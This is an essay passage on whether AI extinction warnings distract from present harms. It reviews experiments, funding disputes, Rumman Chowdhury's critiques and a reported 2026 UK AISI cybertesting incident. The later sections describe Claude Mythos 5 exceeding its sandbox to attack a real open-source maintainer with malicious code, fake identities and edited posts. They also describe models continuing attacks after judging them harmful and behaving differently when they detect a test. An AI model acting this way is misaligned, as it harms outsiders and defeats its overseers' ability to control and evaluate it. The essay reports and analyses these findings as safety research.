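Investment in generative AI, for instance, grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but they thought the success of ChatGPT explained this better than fear of extinction did. They also cited California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. This example supports both sides of the argument, because Newsom had not forgotten present harms but legislators had spent time on a bill that never became law.

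Swoboda and colleagues judged the distraction argument "largely unsupported". They acknowledged some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about bias might want companies to clean up their training data, which might do nothing to reduce extinction risk. Their conclusion rests partly on a lack of evidence that extinction warnings cause the effects critics describe, which is weaker support when few people have looked for that evidence.

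### What headlines do to readers

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether extinction warnings draw attention from present harms, though only in public opinion. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to human survival. Other groups read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

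Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits, mainly on how capable AI was of causing each, how likely each was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. Only the third experiment asked about all three in this form.

The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12 increase was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In the third experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely.

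One result supported the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the experiments, enough for a few to look significant by chance. After correction for the number of tests, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. In the third experiment, the rating rose by 0.11 points, too little to distinguish from no change. So there may be a small effect on how serious people think present harms are, but it did not appear in the third experiment, which was larger.

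The experiments tested the general claim rather than Chowdhury's version, and they could not have shown how extinction warnings affect budgets or laws. A participant could give two dangers equally high scores, but a legislature near the end of its session has to choose between them. Participants also read five headlines once, whereas Richards and colleagues were worried about people across a whole society copying their priorities from one another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the finding as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effect on funding and regulators' attention.

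### Where an extra hour does most good

If extinction warnings do take attention from present harms, critics still have to show that this attention would do more good there. The philosopher Huw Price addressed this point in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a reply to a *Nature* editorial that had urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He suggested commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI that threatens the species.

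Price's rule explains why even an unlikely catastrophe deserves some attention, but how much it deserves depends on what the attention achieves. Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, which is 80 million deaths on average. If a year of extra work removed a thousandth of that risk, it would save 80,000 lives on average, and few projects on present harms could match that. If it removed a billionth, it would save less than one life on average. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much risk such work would remove. Richards and colleagues had a better argument on this point than their asymmetry. They wrote that predicting how a superintelligent system might manipulate people gives regulators nothing concrete to do, whereas existing scams and misinformation give them something to act on.

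In *Are AI existential risks real* (July 2025), Brookings, a think tank that lists Meta among its donors, agreed that building superintelligence without solving alignment would be extremely risky. But it thought the danger was remote and wanted policymakers to spend most of their limited resources on more urgent problems. It argued that progress had slowed and that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research. Progress in 2026 has made both claims out of date. Brookings also said that safety measures would become necessary as general intelligence came closer, so its own reasoning now supports giving existential risk a larger share of attention.

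In September 2025, AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group based in Berlin and Zurich, made an objection that does not depend on AI progress being slow. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp accepted that work on present and long-term risks could in theory support each other. They thought longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions, prevents this. Under this view, they argued, even a 1% chance of extinction outweighs any present harm once it is multiplied by an almost endless series of future generations, and human dignity is left out because it cannot be quantified. They concluded that the two sides could not have a real dialogue while one framework was "designed to override the other".

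This is a serious objection to anyone who reasons that way, and it explains how people who sincerely care about both problems might still neglect one. But the example's 80 million deaths count only people alive today, and Brauner and Chan were worried about the next couple of decades, so someone can reject longtermism and still put extinction first. Müller and Spielkamp's complaint about the 1% is harder to answer. Such figures come from polling experts about something that has never happened, and using them in a calculation can make them look more reliable than they are.

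### Grants, Congress and the British institute

Several critics offered evidence that AI safety and AI ethics compete directly for funding. In *The false choice holding up congressional action on AI*, published in The Hill in late 2023, Okezue Bell and Marc Rotenberg wrote that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, was "siphoning funding opportunities" from ethics organisations. They gave no figures. Müller and Spielkamp later put Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety at $336 million, far more than the Ford grants. The gap does not show that ethics groups lost the money, because Open Philanthropy grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell and might have spent more on global health if it had no interest in AI. Neither pair of critics named an ethics group that lost a grant because its funder had moved to AI safety, which would have been stronger evidence.

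Müller and Spielkamp also reported that Open Philanthropy's fellowship placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This is good evidence of access to Congress, but it doesn't show that the Senate dropped anything as a result. Bell and Rotenberg complained that Congress had not considered the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would require assessments of automated decision systems. But Senator Ed Markey's bill to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons was also waiting, and Bell and Rotenberg blamed much of the delay on the quarrel between the two camps.

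The British institute that Chowdhury had held up to Congress is the clearest case of a public body giving up work on a present harm. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, and the technology secretary wrote to a parliamentary committee that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech (Kyle, 2025). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was among the critics in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The AI Security Institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted that its focus had been on security from the start (Fortune, 2025), but this is hard to reconcile with its earlier work on societal risks.

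Fear of extinction does not seem to have been the main reason the institute dropped bias, though the decision looks like what the distraction argument predicts, since the institute had a single budget. Kyle's priorities were chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and Chowdhury also included the last of these in the list of global problems she gave Congress. He raised the danger of AI acting without human direction only near the end of his letter, and he presented the change to the press as a way to "grow the economy". He also said that other programmes in his department would deal with bias, though he did not say how much money they had.

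Brookings observed that policymakers moved away from existential risk at the Paris AI summit that same month. If extinction warnings had been crowding out attention to present harms, this retreat should have made room for work on bias, but in Britain that work was displaced. One case cannot settle the question, but here national security and economic growth seem to have contributed more to the displacement than fear of extinction did.

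## 2025 and 2026: from extinction warnings to AGI and machine intent

Public talk of extinction had faded by early 2026. In March, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) recalled the warnings of 2023 and remarked that people had since moved on to using AI for work, school and their children's birthday parties. Chowdhury's criticism also shifted in 2025 and 2026, mainly to how AI companies describe their products and what they promise.

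In a 2025 Business Insider interview, summarised by the Berkman Klein Center, Chowdhury called herself a "tech optimist". She said that AI is not a problem in itself and that what matters is how people apply it, and warned users not to let it think for them. The February 2026 Hello Monday podcast episode *The Myth of AI Taking Your Job* introduced her view with the line that people, not AI, had decided to reshape work. Later that month, according to the Economic Security Project's *In the Media*, she argued in a public debate in Washington that AI would not make work obsolete. Her opponents were the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang and the economist Simon Johnson. She put the same idea more bluntly on Future Around & Find Out, where she said "AI isn't doing anything."

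She gave the fullest version soon after the debate, in an interview with Geoff Nielson on the podcast Digital Disruption. In the transcript, Info-Tech Research Group's *AI Is Killing Free Will*, Nielson asks which of the AI companies' narratives people should reject, and she names two.

### The erased database

The first was anthropomorphism, or describing a machine as if it had human thoughts, feelings or intentions. Chowdhury pointed out that companies choose to make chatbots write things like "I feel" and "I'm sorry". She saw more of this in Anthropic, which she called the "quote unquote good guys", than in OpenAI. She objected to Anthropic's use of words such as "intent" and "manipulation" and to its team on AI model welfare, calling all of it "theater".

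She thinks this language makes people afraid of the technology and lets companies avoid blame. Her example was a headline saying that an AI model had erased a company's database. If a server caught fire, she said, nobody would write that it had deleted the data by spontaneously combusting; they would say that a product had failed. This extends her argument about moral outsourcing to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by operating other software. In her view, an agent just executes a command, and when it goes wrong, someone may have specified the command badly or its builders may have failed to prevent bad decisions.

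Saying "this product failed" draws attention back to the builder but doesn't tell customers what went wrong, which they need to know. An agent that loses data because a disk is full needs a different repair from one that runs a delete command nobody asked for. "The company's agent deleted a customer's database without permission" would identify both the company and the fault.

Chowdhury is right that some people take the humanlike style literally. According to the show notes of Future Around & Find Out, about once a month she gets an email from a stranger who thinks AI is alive. But she criticised a chatbot's apologies together with a researcher's description of what an agent did, and these are different kinds of language.

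### AGI and profit

The second narrative was AGI. Chowdhury told Info-Tech Research Group that most people hear the term and picture a film such as *Terminator* or *Her*, in which a machine can interact with them as a person would. She said companies now define it economically, and gave OpenAI's definition as the automation of all tasks of economic value. She thinks the talk of a noble mission for humanity hides a plan to automate people's work and "further consolidate wealth and power".

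Defining AGI in terms of economic value does little to hide a profit motive. Chowdhury's better point is that the public can take the term to mean a scientific quest while investors take it to mean savings on wages, and a company benefits from both interpretations.

This has little bearing on whether AGI would be dangerous. A system that could do every paid job could do the jobs of hackers, weapons engineers and AI researchers, even if it was nothing like a person. So the economic definition of AGI fits the case for existential risk better than the film version does.

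### Eighteen months

Chowdhury also thinks predictions of sudden upheaval stop people from planning. She called the claim that all jobs will be automated in the next 18 months "ridiculous and unfounded". She compared it to hearing that a meteor will hit the Earth tomorrow, which would also leave people with nothing useful to do.

As an example, she said that young people, especially programmers, are struggling to find first jobs, which is a problem people could work on. But she said a senior engineer who expects to be out of work soon will look after himself instead of making room for juniors. She added that companies are automating the junior jobs in which people learn to tell good AI output from bad, so those companies may later run short of the experts they need. She would rather ask how today's second-year students can do well over the next three to five years.

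This example is stronger than the general claim because it identifies a group, a problem and a period in which employers and colleges could act. But Chowdhury offered no evidence that alarming predictions make people plan less, and a discouraging prediction can still be correct. If there were a fair chance of mass automation within 18 months, second-year students would be among the people who most needed to know.

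She expected some fields to be automated, but slowly. She counted cybersecurity among the "AI proof jobs" because it needs human judgement. Nielson replied that parts of it, such as threat detection, were among the first to be automated. By that summer, the British government was testing how well AI agents could break into computer networks unaided.

### The Mythos 5 test

The testers worked for the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which had dropped bias from its work the year before. In July 2026 they gave several models a hacking challenge on a simulated network and ran it 122 times. To measure the models' full capabilities, they left internet access open and switched off the developers' misuse filters. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, targeting real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos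 5 was responsible for 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created several fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

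Chowdhury's idea of a badly specified command explains part of this. In some runs UK AISI had set up the task wrongly, so it appeared to have no permitted solution, and the testers had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But the same behaviour appeared in some runs with correct instructions.

Mythos 5 had also described the people it was targeting as "personas" in the exercise. If it had mistaken a real person for a fictional one, better information should have stopped it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this for UK AISI by replaying the incident. A model can take in only so much text, so on long tasks software periodically condenses its earlier work into a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code, replaced its misleading words with neutral ones, and then added up to 16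 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test.

They used each version in two ways. First, the model continued the task for up to 50 turns while another program simulated the responses, so nothing reached the real internet. They ran this part 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification. Second, they asked the model directly whether the attack was within the rules and whether it would harm a real person.

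After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would do harm and was out of bounds. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications in place. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs.

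Five of the six other models in the main comparison, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also often attacked after answering that doing so would harm real people. The gap depended on how the question was worded. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in Mythos 5 and two other Anthropic models and slight or absent in the rest. Opus 5.5, the newest Anthropic model in the comparison, never attacked.

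Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a fictional world, although the year was in fact 2026. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of bad reason, all of which favoured the conclusion that allowed the attack. They called this "motivated reasoning" and suspected that training had rewarded conclusions that let a model finish its task, whether or not the evidence supported them. They acknowledged that their evidence for this cause was indirect because they lacked details of the training.

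### Two readings of one attack

The incident can be read as a product failure with identifiable owners. Anthropic trained the model, and UK AISI connected it to the internet, removed the filters and had no monitor built to watch the test as it ran. The software developer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents under these conditions attacked real targets. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, wrote that the incident and similar ones at OpenAI and Anthropic had raised questions about liability. In its opening sentence, it named Anthropic as the builder, as Chowdhury would want, but said that the agent had acted "without human instruction". People had told the agent to solve a hacking challenge, though not to deceive anyone.

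The incident can also be read as a small, early example of AI systems acting against their developers' wishes, which alignment researchers had long warned about. Nobody at Anthropic or UK AISI wanted to attack a stranger's project.

These readings do not conflict over who is responsible, since Anthropic has to answer for Mythos 5 under either.

They do conflict with the narrower claim that an agent only executes commands. Clear facts about the maintainer changed the model's answers but not its actions. A direct prohibition worked much better, so commands matter a great deal, but it still failed in 12% of the replays. That prohibition was in the summary, and it might have worked even better in the original instructions. The comparison with a burning server also fails here, because a server does not look for another route when the first one is blocked.

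In the text it produced before acting, Mythos 5 tended towards conclusions that let the task continue. The researchers could count how often this happened without attributing feelings to the model. Human vocabulary can mislead here, which supports Chowdhury. We would call a person callous for admitting that an attack would hurt someone and then going ahead with it, but Järviniemi and colleagues offered a more mundane explanation for the model's behaviour, that its alignment training may carry over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks.

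Which reading people accept affects what they do next. If the set-up was the whole problem, closing the internet connection solves it. UK AISI tightened its controls, on the principle that containment should not depend on a model "choosing not to test its boundaries". Chowdhury had given ordinary users similar advice in the spring. She had an agent send her a daily list of cheap e-books, but thought it "insane" that others were giving agents access to their bank accounts. Restricting access makes sense on both readings, but companies buy agents for tasks that require it.

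A monitor that reads a model's reasoning may miss what gets past those restrictions. Järviniemi and colleagues noted that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident at the company, because the model's reasoning described the action as acceptable. Anthropic reported that this was one of four incidents in which Claude had been told it was in a simulation but was connected to the open internet by mistake. Fixing the connection would not correct the reasoning that led the model to treat the action as acceptable.

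### Autumn 2026

By then the extinction warnings had returned. In August Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer and a signatory of the 2023 statement, told Fortune (2026) that the chance of extinction was "not zero" and that anything more precise would be a guess. In September Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could kill everyone by 2030. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI and had just joined its board, wrote that he expected people to permanently lose control of any superintelligence built without better alignment, and that most people could then die. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), which quoted him, noted that a 10% estimate can simply mean great uncertainty when used inside a laboratory, but that almost nobody would accept those odds from a plane or a drug. The alignment researchers Evan Hubinger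 and Geoffrey Irving also issued public warnings that autumn, Christiano issued another in November, and leaders of AI companies called for slower development.

Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon had not said what anyone was supposed to do about the risk. Chowdhury's complaint about the meteor is similar. The calls for slower development partly answer it, because governments and companies can act on them.

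Some critics still saw self-interest in the warnings. They have a point, since a company that calls its technology powerful enough to end humanity is also advertising it. A company that slowed down alone would lose customers, unlike one that only signed the 2023 statement, but a slowdown imposed on everyone could protect whoever is ahead, much as licensing could. So it matters who would have to slow down and who would decide. Suspicion of the companies is also a good reason to rely on outside testers such as UK AISI, which sells no models and published its own mistakes along with Anthropic's.

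Chowdhury gave the interviews described here before the July incident. A search for her name found no comment from her on the incident or the autumn's warnings, though she may have made one.

### Present and measurable

In 2023, Chowdhury drew a distinction for Congress between discrimination by systems already in use and fears of autonomous machines. The Mythos 5 incident doesn't fit neatly into either category. It had an identifiable target, as the cropping complaints did, and researchers could measure how often the behaviour occurred. In a second experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models repeatedly through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Mythos 5.1, the next version of Anthropic's model, in 0.3%. This problem already exists, and the research that exposed it is close to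 the outside testing she had asked Congress to support.

These measurements are less reliable than Twitter's were because a language model may behave differently when its input suggests a test. A cropping model returns the same crop whether an auditor or a user supplies the photograph. The newer Anthropic models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but also identified the exercise as an alignment test more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement was real. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a statement that the responses it received were fabricated, so its 32% result may not reflect what it would do on the real internet. In separate tests, UK AISI found that two earlier Claude models did not spontaneously sabotage safety research, but could not rule out that they had behaved well because they detected the test.

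No one can yet measure the risk of extinction. The July incident supports the claim that training can produce behaviour developers did not intend, but it is weak evidence that people could lose the power to stop that behaviour. None of the agents tried to break out of the isolated machines they ran on, and UK AISI ended every run within an hour of the first alert. UK AISI was less reassured about the attacks themselves. It wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.
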